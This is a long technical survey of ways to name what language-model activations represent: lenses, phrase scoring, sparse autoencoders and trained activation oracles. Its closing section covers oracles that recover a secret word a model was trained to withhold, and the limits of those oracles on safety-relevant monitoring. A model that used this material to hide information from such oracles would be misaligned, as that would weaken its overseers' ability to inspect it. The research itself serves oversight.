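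Some word will always have the lowest mismatch, so this method also needs a threshold. But its scores are easier to interpret than cosines because they measure how much of the effect a label reproduces. By that measure, the 2.1 percent that Zhang and colleagues found for their written instructions is clearly a failed translation.

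## Matching against words in context and whole phrases

A vector can fail to match any word because it represents something that no word expresses, or because the reference set lacks the matching entry. The scores look the same in both cases, but one can test for the second by keeping the vectors fixed and changing the reference set.

When Krojer and colleagues compared their image vectors with words in the context of whole sentences, 68 percent of the vectors had a fitting word, up from 32 percent with token embeddings and 24 percent with the unembedding matrix. If the judge is right, at least 36 percent of the vectors had lacked a match only because of what the researchers had compared them with.

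### Words in context

Unlike a token embedding, the activation over a word in a middle layer depends on the words before it. LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues introduced, uses such activations as its reference set:

1. Run the language model on a large collection of sentences, and store the activation over each word at several layers, together with the sentence.
2. Compute the cosine between the vector under study and every stored activation.
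3. Return the sentences with the highest scores, marking the word that matched.

The sentences were 2.99 million captions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with short descriptions of their parts. The researchers stored activations from eight layers and kept at most 20 per token, about six million vectors for a typical model in the study. For a patch showing a church tower, one of the nearest entries was "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". Because the whole sentence is available, the method can also return words that span several tokens, such as "belfry", which the tokenizer splits into "b", "elf" and "ry".

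Nine of the 15 models were combinations of three language models with three image encoders. The researchers trained only a small network to connect the two parts, so the language models themselves never adapted to images. In these nine models, the three lenses gave very different pictures:

| Lens | Vectors with a fitting word |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Below 25% in early layers, but 60–80% in late layers of the models built on OLMo |
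| Embedding lens | 34–62% in models built on OLMo, 20–50% with Llama 3, below 20% with Qwen2 |
| LatentLens | 60–85% in almost all layers of almost all models |

LatentLens shows little difference between Qwen2 and OLMo in how meaningful their image vectors are. The embedding lens makes the vectors seem much less meaningful in Qwen2, so it was mostly measuring how well its reference set suited each model. The tuned lens did not help. One of the image encoders had learned from pictures alone, and its vectors still matched sensible words.

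LatentLens searches all the stored layers at once, and its results help explain why the embedding lens did so badly. Image vectors that had just entered the language model were usually closest to words from layer 8 or 16, where the model had already processed the words' context. In Qwen2 with one of the encoders, the closest words came from layer 16 regardless of the image vector's layer. Fan and colleagues independently found that image vectors are similar in length to middle-layer activations, and that feeding them directly into the middle layers was sufficient. The embedding lens compares image vectors with words at a stage of processing that the image vectors have in effect skipped.

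Fan and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of image vectors carry no information about the particular image. These include the two groups nearest to "igh" and "jav", and a much larger group whose nearest tokens are mostly punctuation and parts of words. Because these vectors stay almost the same for every picture, no reference set can match them to words that describe a particular one. Both teams tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, where LatentLens found fitting words for 55 to 62 percent of the vectors. That is close to the 60 percent that Fan and colleagues consider informative, but the methods differ so much that the agreement could be a coincidence.

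### Does a larger reference set match more by luck?

Six million entries offer many more chances of an accidental match than 50,000 do, but the effect on the scores is small. In an evenly spread space of 4,096 dimensions, the best cosine for a random vector rises from about 0.066 to 0.082. Krojer and colleagues also repeated their search with random samples of the stored activations, using three of the models and four layers:

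| Share of the reference set | Vectors with a fitting word |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

A set a thousand times smaller still produced most of the matches, so the sheer number of entries can't be what makes LatentLens successful.

The choice of entries is a more serious concern. LatentLens takes its entries from photograph captions, which are full of words like "tree", "wall" and "white" that suit some part of many photographs, while the other lenses use the model's token list, which is full of word fragments and computer code that suit almost none. LatentLens would therefore get better verdicts even if all three lenses picked their entries at random. If a random caption word seemed to fit a patch one time in five, at least one of five random words would seem to fit 67 percent of the time, which is about the share that LatentLens achieved with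 its top five.

The most useful baseline would be to judge words that LatentLens returned for a different picture. One could also restrict the embedding lens to words that occur in the captions, so that any remaining advantage of LatentLens would come from context rather than a more suitable vocabulary.

Three of the ready-made models provide some evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation. Their scores fell sharply in certain layers, and in a November 2026 update Krojer and colleagues traced this to hubs, a few stored activations that had become the nearest neighbours of most image vectors, whatever the picture showed. So the judge accepted fewer matches when they didn't depend on the picture. However, the hubs may have been unusually unsuitable words, so this doesn't give a precise baseline.

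To remove the hubs, the researchers standardised each coordinate separately for image vectors and for words, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The share of vectors with a fitting word then stayed at roughly 50 to 80 percent in all layers. Two of these models had averaged only 33 to 35 percent before the correction, so the result can depend on the scaling of the reference set as well as its contents.

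The captions also limit what LatentLens can find. It will still match a vector for something that captions rarely mention, such as a legal argument, to the nearest caption word. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words they found have any bearing on what the models do.

### The J-lens

LatentLens changes the reference set but not the activation. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) keeps the unembedding matrix as the reference set but first maps the activation forward to the final layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

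A small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final activations at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final activation per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of $h_{\ell,t}$. The J-lens uses the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

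over positions and over 1,000 short texts. With $W_U$ as the unembedding matrix, the probabilities that it assigns to the tokens are

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Suppose the later layers of a two-dimensional model add, on average, three times the first coordinate to the second. An activation of (1, 0) then becomes $J_\ell h_\ell = (1, 3)$. If word A has the vector (1, 0) and word B has (0, 1), the logit lens scores A at 1 and B at 0. The J-lens, ignoring normalisation, scores A at 1 and B at 3. The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

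According to Gurnee and colleagues, the J-lens produces a list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts. Averaging matters because the Jacobian for one text also reflects how the model happens to use a concept there. The J-lens thus matches vectors to words by the vectors' effects without trying out every word in a vector's place, but it assumes that these effects are linear and the same in every context.

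In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question that required it to identify Mars before answering "red". Through successive layers, the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but returned fragments such as "vah" in earlier layers. The tuned lens returned "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model, skipping the intermediate step, as expected of a lens trained to match the output.

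The J-lens ranked such unspoken intermediate words higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets of prompts that the researchers tried. On questions with an intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for that step also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

### A small part of the activation with a large effect

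Token directions account for only a small part of what an activation contains. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation by a sum of J-lens vectors. They used about 25 vectors per activation because adding more helped no more than adding random directions. These sums never explained more than 10 percent of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained.

That small part can still determine a model's answer. The researchers computed an average activation for each of many concepts and split it into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped one sport for another in its activations. They rescaled both parts to the same size. Swapping the J-lens part brought the new sport into the model's top five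 answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

The result is less surprising than it seems, because Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens from effects on the model's output, so its directions should be good at changing what the model says. The experiments with unspoken steps such as "Mars" are better evidence that models also compute with these directions. Either way, the share of an activation that words can reconstruct is a poor measure of how much those words matter.

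The J-lens also has limits. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens misses content there that the model could put into words or whether there is none to find. Even in the middle layers, some of the top tokens make no sense to a reader. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these tokens may come from averaging errors, concepts with no single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise.

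### Nearest tokens in the deepest layers

In the last few layers, the nearest tokens mostly stop reflecting the input and instead predict the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the "ook" in "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" in a range of middle layers. In the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word the model was writing.

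The logit lens shows a similar shift away from the input. Krojer and colleagues gave one of their models a picture of text. For the part showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are continuations of the word.

But representations in late layers can still match words that describe the input. For ordinary photographs, the logit lens produced more fitting words in the late layers of most models than in the early ones, and LatentLens stayed above 50 percent even in the last layer of the nine purpose-built models. A nearest token from a late layer may therefore describe the input or predict the output. To tell which, one needs to compare it with the model's actual next token.

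### "Black hole" and "black coffee"

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts that are single tokens. The phrase "prompt injection" appears in its output as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to notice that they belong together. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot". The token "black" could come from an activation that represents a black hole or from one that represents black coffee.

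Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" is not a good way to represent the phrase "black hole". Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that the sum is the same for "hole black", although word order affects meaning.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the template lens, which extends the reference set to a list of words chosen in advance. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the ends of those passages to get $\mu_w$, and then computed

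$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Subtracting $\mu$ is the same centring as before. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

This lens returned "blackmail" where the J-lens had returned only "black". It also made new interventions possible. When the researchers replaced the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model's answer about the nationality of Swan Lake's composer changed from Russian to German. However, a few irrelevant words kept appearing near the top of the results, as hubs do, and the lens can't find a phrase that isn't on its list of candidates.

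### Proposing phrases and scoring them

Concept Lens, the method of Gong and colleagues, builds a new reference set for each activation. It has a proposing step and a scoring step.

The method proposes phrases by taking tokens from different parts of the J-lens ranking and treating each as the possible first token of a phrase. It gives the model the original text, a statement that a reader of this text will think of a concept, and the first token. The model then completes the phrase. For example, if the text is about gravity strong enough to trap light and the first token is "black", the model is likely to produce "black hole" rather than "black coffee".

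To score a phrase $C$, the method needs a vector for it. It asks the model to remember the phrase and follows this with an unrelated sentence: "The capital of France is Paris." It then reads the activations $h_t(C)$ over that sentence, subtracts the usual activation $\mu_t$ at each position and takes a weighted average:

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big).$$

The sentence about Paris is always the same, so any differences between these vectors must come from the phrases. The method adjusts $v_C$ to the layer under study, applies the J-lens to both $v_C$ and the original activation, and ranks the phrases by the cosine between the results. The ranking also includes single tokens. A phrase's score does not depend on how likely the model was to propose it.

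To check the vectors, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens and split each in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector computed from the pieces was closest to the J-lens vector of the original word in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases. Averaging the vectors of the two pieces worked at most 66.8 percent of the time.

For the main test, they wrote 2,400 incomplete sentences that require the model to infer an unnamed concept of two to four tokens. In one example, the model has to infer "black hole" in order to answer "event horizon". The J-lens ranked "black" eighth there, and Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first. A success meant that the right concept was in the top ten at any of a range of middle layers. The averages over five models, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, were as follows:

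| Method | Right phrase in the reference set | Right phrase in the top ten | Top ten when researchers supplied the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens that computes the Jacobian with a modified backward pass, according to the documentation in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. Gong and colleagues link its advantage to better results in early layers, which suggests that the noise there comes at least partly from the J-lens itself.

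The first two columns show that the differences in the methods' overall success come mainly from how often the reference set contained the right phrase. When it did, all three methods put the phrase in the top ten 84 to 88 percent of the time. When the template lens found no match, the right phrase was usually missing from the list, even though Gong and colleagues had tripled the list to 38,400 entries.

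The proposing step also creates a risk that the method infers the answer from the text instead of the activation. The model sees the original text when it proposes phrases, and when it was also given the correct first token, it completed the right phrase in 89.9 percent of cases. Only the score, therefore, can provide evidence about the activation. To check the scoring step, Gong and colleagues kept the candidate phrases fixed and replaced the activation with one from a paired sentence. The ranking shifted towards the concept that the paired sentence required. Random rankings would have put a supplied phrase in the top ten less than 1 percent of the time.

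### Swapping one phrase for another

Gong and colleagues then tested whether models use these phrase vectors. They took pairs of sentences that ask for the same property of two different concepts, removed the first concept's vector from the activations and added the second's. If the model computes its answer from the concept, the answer should change to fit the second concept.

A swap counted as clean if the new answer entered the model's top ten and the old one dropped out. J-lens swaps were clean in 16 to 59 percent of trials, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 10 percent for the template lens and at most 2 percent for random directions. Removing the first concept without adding the second rarely produced the new answer, so disrupting the model doesn't by itself explain the effect.

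This is good evidence that many of the vectors contribute to the computation, although the criterion is lenient because the new answer needn't be the model's first choice. The failures are harder to interpret, because the vector might be a poor match for the concept or the model might have reached its answer without the intermediate concept. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not represent the concept they expected.

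Phrases can also reveal differences that single tokens would obscure. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent and a contradictory version of a puzzle. Concept Lens returned "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one.

### Models that reason in vectors

Many language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of these steps with vectors. The model uses its final activation at one position as the input at the next, without choosing a token in between. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied the logit lens to two such models, Coconut and CODI, which they built on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B.

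In one arithmetic problem, the task is to find the total time someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Coconut's reasoning vectors were matched to vocabulary tokens, they contained the same steps that a person would write down. The top three tokens for the first vector included "3" and "10", and the top token for the second was "30". The fourth vector had "5" and "8" near the top, and the top token for the fifth was "40". The last vector gave the answer, "70".

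Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for such solutions automatically. They worked backwards from the answer and required the numbers used in each step to appear among the top ten tokens before that step's result. They recovered a complete correct solution for up to 65 to 93 percent of the problems that the models answered correctly, and less often when the answer was wrong.

Some of these are probably due to luck. Six vectors with ten tokens each give about 60 tokens to choose from, small numbers are common, and the typical problem had five acceptable solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method is a better safeguard. It proposes steps from the tokens without access to the correct solution, changes the problem, and checks whether the tokens change as those steps imply. For instance, if the number of crosswords rises from 3 to 4, "30" should become "40". This method confirmed a solution for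 most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones.

On two sets of logic problems, by contrast, the models gave almost the same answers when the researchers removed all the reasoning vectors. Words read from those vectors can't explain answers that don't depend on the vectors.

The arithmetic results come from conditions that favour the logit lens. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, with vectors replacing the written steps, and those vectors come from the final layer, which best matches the unembedding matrix. The models were also small, with at most about a billion parameters. The high recovery rates may not hold for a larger model that learned to reason in vectors without written examples, because its training would do less to keep the vectors close to words.

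## Splitting a vector into named features

In the crossword problem, the top tokens for Coconut's first reasoning vector included both "3" and "10", and neither alone would have been an adequate label. If features add together, as the linear representation hypothesis claims, most activations hold several concepts at once. A sum of words should then describe an activation better than a single word, which can leave concepts out or name something that isn't there.

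Suppose the vectors for three words are dog = (1, 0, 0), beach = (0, 1, 0) and seal = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). "Seal" lies between the other two because seals are animals that rest on beaches. If a photograph of a dog on a beach has the vector dog + beach = (1, 1, 0), its cosine is 0.71 with both "dog" and "beach", but 0.94 with "seal". The nearest word is therefore "seal", and the match would pass almost any threshold, even though there is no seal in the picture and the sum of "dog" and "beach" fits the vector exactly.

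Almost any vector can be written as a weighted sum of word vectors, just as almost any vector has a nearest word, and this is a weakness of both methods. With 15,000 word vectors in 512 dimensions and no limit on the weights, infinitely many sums usually equal a given vector, so a sum is informative only if it has few terms. Researchers can fix the words first and look for a short sum that fits, or learn a set of directions first and look for names afterwards.

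### Starting from words

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, wrote its image vectors as sums of word vectors. Their vocabulary had 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from image captions, without near-duplicates. If $z$ is an image's vector and the columns of $C$ are the vocabulary's vectors, SpLiCE looks for the weights $w$ that solve

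$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i w_i.$$

The first term measures how badly the sum fits, and the second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. In most experiments, 5 to 20 weights remained nonzero. Bhalla and colleagues excluded negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite (it is unclear, for example, what "minus tiger" would look like in a photograph).

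We use the penalty in place of the number of words, which is much harder to minimise. It can bring back the misleading word, because a single word that lies between two concepts incurs a smaller penalty than using both. If we scale the beach photograph's vector to length 1 and set $\lambda$ to 0.1, the solution is 0.41 dog + 0.41 beach + 0.30 seal. Above a $\lambda$ of about 0.24, the solution is "seal" alone.

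CLIP's image and text vectors also lie in different parts of the space, a mismatch known as the modality gap. The average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two photographs and between two captions, but close to zero between a photograph and a caption. Image vectors must therefore share a large component that text vectors lack, and vice versa, so adding up words with positive weights builds up the text component instead of the image one. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted the average image vector from each image vector and the average vocabulary vector from each word vector, then rescaled everything to length 1. To turn a sum of words back into a CLIP vector, they added the average image vector and rescaled again. Their results were worse on every measure when they did not subtract the averages.

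SpLiCE also assumes that CLIP represents a combination of things as the sum of their vectors. To test this, the researchers placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the combined image's vector with a weighted sum of the two original vectors. The weights were near 0.5, as expected, but the cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the combined image's vector was only about 0.76, so the sum accounted for 58 percent of that vector's squared length. For two captions joined together, the cosine similarity was 0.88.

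To measure what the sums lose, Bhalla and colleagues used them in place of CLIP's own vectors to classify images, choosing the class whose text vector was closest:

| Image collection | Accuracy with CLIP's vectors | Accuracy with sums of 20–35 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

The sums can also guide interventions. When the researchers removed the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" from the sums for photographs of faces, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 69 percent, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97 to 96 percent.

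But the sums were often no closer to the original vectors than sums of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly meaningless "noise", which would explain why accuracy stays high. Some of it must come from gaps in the vocabulary, though. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that have no entry among the 15,000, and adding the class names improved accuracy considerably. SpLiCE had no entry for curly-coated retrievers either, but described them well as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

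### Starting from directions

SpLiCE works with a fixed dictionary, while other methods learn theirs from data, a contrast that *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) draws. The most common tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. For an activation $x$, it computes

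$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$, where $S$ penalises having many active entries. The function $\sigma$ removes negative entries. In the TopK version, it keeps only the $k$ largest entries and no penalty is necessary. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is that feature's strength in $x$. There are usually many more features than dimensions, to allow for superposition.

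$W_{\text{dec}} f$ is the same kind of sum as $Cw$ in SpLiCE, but training chooses the columns, so they come without names. The usual way to name and test a feature is as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and collect the passages that activate the feature most.
2. Have a person or a language model read them and write a short description.
3. Give the description to a language model, together with new passages, and ask it which ones activate the feature.

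The score is based on how often these predictions are right. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't, so guessing would score about 0.5. Descriptions for dictionaries of about 32,000 features scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

### How a wrong name can pass

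The test measures whether a name and a feature occur together in ordinary text, so a wrong name can score well. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "wait", which is common when models reason step by step. If 90 of the 100 activating passages contain reasoning and only 10 of the others do, the name "reasoning" will score 0.9.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparsity makes autoencoders likely to learn features that respond to cues, such as the word "wait", rather than to reasoning. In the paper's model, an activation contains a fixed cue plus reasoning content that varies over many directions. For example, the cue might have size 1, and the content might have the same total size spread over 100 directions, about 0.1 in each. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.25 from every entry and sets anything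 smaller to zero, the cue survives at 0.75, but less than 1 percent of the content's squared length remains. The model is simplified, but it explains why an autoencoder might learn the cue even when the activation also contains reasoning content.

They then tested real features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text, and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features they examined, a language model wrote passages without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No feature passed every test. The criteria were strict, and a feature for one particular kind of reasoning might fail them, but calling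 most of the candidates "reasoning" features clearly claimed too much.

High scores don't even require a trained dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three baseline autoencoders. One kept the encoder fixed at random values, one kept the features fixed at random values, and one kept each feature at a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. These baselines scored 0.87 on automated naming, compared with 0.90 for normal training. The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at a right angle to it. Still, the naming test depends only on when a feature is active, not on its direction, so a good score is weak evidence that the direction means anything.

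### Does another run find the same features?

Training starts from random numbers, and different starts lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random start, and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other run. The runs shared 42 percent of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M and 30 percent of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a run's features appeared in no other run.

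Some of these features had very good names. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its counterpart in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two features was only 0.10.

The newest results make the problem look more orderly. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They also compared other types, each with 16,384 features:

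| Type (features active at once) | Variance explained | In at least 95% of other runs | In at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty (62) | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (58) | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK (64) | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the types that reconstructed activations better had fewer features that almost always reappeared. More training reduced the share of TopK features that almost never reappeared, but this share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Removing these features, even four times as many, did much less harm to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing the reliable ones.

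Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to geometry. If several true features lie in one plane, many different sets of directions describe the plane equally well, and each run may find a different set. In artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 in a single plane, the 80 reappeared almost every time and the 20 in only about a quarter of the runs. Real unstable features behaved similarly, since they spanned much the same lower-dimensional regions from run to run. A name for one such feature would therefore describe a direction specific to one run.

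The amount of training data also affects which features a dictionary learns, even after reconstruction stops improving much. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one design, only 2 percent of features had a close match after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already near its final quality. One feature for medical topics had only a medium similarity to its best match, which responded to mathematical expressions and code.

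### Are the features basic units?

Even a feature that every run finds could be a compound of simpler ones. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, uses two active features for a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. A penalty on the number of active features therefore favours the larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why a larger dictionary may contain more compounds instead of finer parts.

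To look for features that combine simpler ones, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 features of an autoencoder for GPT-2. The second autoencoder approximated each feature as a sum of about four parts from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given a feature's parts, a language model picked the right description from five options 73 percent of the time. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the features, so the Einstein feature could also contain something specific to Einstein.

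Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of basic features. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save effort with the single word "sidewalktree", but describing a tree alone would then take "sidewalktree" plus a word for the absence of a sidewalk. The paper proves that if activations are sums of a few basic features, no dictionary can describe them exactly with fewer active features, and a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

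The proof assumes that the strengths of basic features vary independently. A single "blue square" direction fixes the ratio of blue to square, so it can't exactly represent something faintly blue and very square. If colours and shapes are either present or absent, as in the blue square example, the proof doesn't apply, and the nine compounds still halve the number of active features. Features that always occur together are harder still, because reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

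Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components. Some broad features, such as one for words starting with "a", disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in the largest ones. They didn't disappear when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, so some of the splitting in earlier studies may come from limiting that number too strictly.

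These results are good evidence that many directions are more than accidents of one dictionary, but weaker evidence that the directions are basic, because Peng and colleagues also counted a cosine of 0.7 as a match. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so "sidewalktree" could count as a match for "tree".

### What the dictionary leaves out

The usual measure of how much a dictionary captures is the fraction of variance explained,

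$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. It is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than the average and 1 if it is exact. The GPT-2 dictionaries in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison left 10 to 17 percent unexplained, and the normally trained ones that Korznikov and colleagues compared with their baselines left about 15 percent. Larger dictionaries help slowly. In Leask and colleagues' series for GPT-2, 64 times as many features cut the squared error by 56 percent.

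The part of a vector that a dictionary fails to reconstruct contains recognisable concepts. Leask and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "make sure" in a dictionary of 1,536 features. The dictionary of 768 had no similar feature, and its reconstructions were worse where the phrase occurred. They also cite earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet in which only a larger dictionary had features for certain chemical elements.

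A dictionary can score high despite many such omissions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. The test was hard, with about 20 features active at a time in only 100 dimensions, so real dictionaries may do better. But rare features add so little to the average error that a dictionary can miss thousands of them and score almost as well. Even a small remainder can matter, as the swaps with the J-lens showed.

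### Features without a name

If nobody can name a feature, human vocabulary may lack a word for it, but there are other possible reasons. The feature may be a mixture that another run would divide differently, or a compound of parts that each have a name. For example, one feature in Peng and colleagues' smaller dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which the largest dictionary mostly represented separately. The labelling model may also have seen too few examples.

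Whether a feature can be named depends partly on the method used to find it. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Coherent Representations* that sparsity limits how many inputs a feature responds to but not which ones, so those inputs may have nothing in common. They added a training objective that requires each feature's inputs to lie close together. On token embeddings from the language model BERT, this produced features for years, kinship terms, place names and units of measurement, while requiring only that values be non-negative produced almost no recognisable categories.

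An unnamed feature is better evidence of a gap in human vocabulary if it reappears across runs and dictionary sizes, if changing it affects the model, and if its inputs clearly belong together. Even then, the vocabulary may lack only a single word for something that a phrase can describe. For example, English has no single word for the feature for country names in Supreme Court citations, but one phrase describes it well enough to predict most of its activity.

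## Describing a vector in sentences

The volume bound limits what a fixed list of entries can cover, but sentences don't come from a fixed list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^L$ sequences of $L$ tokens, so the number of possible descriptions grows exponentially with length.

With a distance threshold of $r = 0.5$, full coverage of $k$ dimensions takes at least $2^k$ entries. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by 50,000, or about $2^{15.6}$, so the bound permits full coverage of about 15.6 more dimensions. With 263 tokens, the bound permits full coverage of 4,096 dimensions.

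Most of these sequences are gibberish. If only 16 continuations make sense at each step, each token adds 4 dimensions instead of 15.6. At that rate, 4,096 dimensions take 1,024 tokens, but the 22 dimensions of Mabrok's highest TwoNN estimate take only six. There are probably enough sensible sentences, but far too many to search one by one, so researchers have a language model write a description of the vector instead.

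### From prompts to activation oracles

Two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, copy an activation into a prompt that asks for an interpretation and let the model complete the prompt. Watkins's definition prompts did much the same with points in the input space. These methods depend on a model's existing ability to describe its own activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training a model for the task works substantially better.

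An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as what language a text is in. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes how to give the oracle an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the second layer the activation is scaled to the length of the vector at that token's position and added to it. Training requires questions with known answers. Some are about a hidden instruction that the original model received, and others ask for the tokens just before or after the activation's position.

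Oracles can recover information that a model leaves out of its output. In one example from Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without using it, and an oracle identified the word from the model's activations.

But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made things up when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion. An oracle that has learned to predict nearby tokens can roughly reconstruct the text and answer from that, as anyone with the text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced both the vagueness and the invention.

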